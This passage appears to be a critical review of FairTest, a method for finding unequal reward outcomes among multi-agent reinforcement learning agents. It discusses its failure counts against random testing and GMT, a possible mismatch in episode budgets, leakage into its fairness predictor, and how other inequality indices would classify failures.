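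Three measures guide the search: the Jain index of the agents' total rewards, a prediction of whether the episode will be fair, and the agents' uncertainty about their next actions. Only the actual Jain index determines whether an episode counts as a failure. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at random episodes, so that failures would be clearly unequal but not too common. The thresholds were 0.80 for a navigation task and the Predator-Prey game, and 0.67 for a foraging task.

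The table shows the average number of failures over ten runs. IQL trains the agents separately, and QMIX trains them jointly. GMT is an existing method that generates unusual starting positions.

| Task and training method | Random testing | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, IQL | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Navigation, QMIX | 96 | 736 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, IQL | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4,707 | 6,369 | 19,403 |
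| Predator-Prey, IQL | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |
| Predator-Prey, QMIX | 433 | 273 | 1,931 |

FairTest found the most failures in every case, but it may have run more episodes than the other methods. Each method is supposed to have a budget of 18,000 episodes, yet FairTest found more failures than that in the foraging task. The budget matches three rounds with four populations of 1,500 episodes each, which leaves out the 7,500 random episodes that FairTest runs at the start of every round. If these came on top of the budget, FairTest ran about 40,500 episodes, or 2.25 times as many as the other methods. If the other methods' failure counts were multiplied by 2.25, FairTest would still be well ahead in foraging and Predator-Prey, but GMT would overtake it in navigation.

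The fairness predictor is less impressive than its accuracy suggests. On Predator-Prey with IQL, it ranks a random fair episode above a random unfair one 99.7% of the time, compared with 88.2% without reward information. But the reward information includes the coefficient of variation, which is equivalent to J, so the predictor is given a slightly coarser version of what it has to predict. The researchers acknowledge that this gain is expected. The predictor can still save time by selecting recorded episodes to develop further.

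A different index could change which episodes count as failures. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.67 for foraging because Jain's index is 2/3 when one agent gets nothing and the other two share equally, as in (0, 1, 1). But it is also 2/3 for (1, 1, 4), where every agent gets something. The Gini coefficient is 0.333 in both cases. The Atkinson index at ε = 1 is 1 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so a threshold of 0.5 on that index would count only the first as a failure. That would suit a test for neglected agents, but a test for domination by one agent would need to catch the second case. One of the three foragers is also twice as strong as the others, so unequal rewards could result from ability.

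The failure counts cannot show how many episodes belong to each type. However, FairTest's code is public and already records every agent's reward at each step, so researchers could rerun the foraging task and compute all three indices on the same episodes. For Predator-Prey, where all rewards are negative, they would first need to choose a different quantity to measure.
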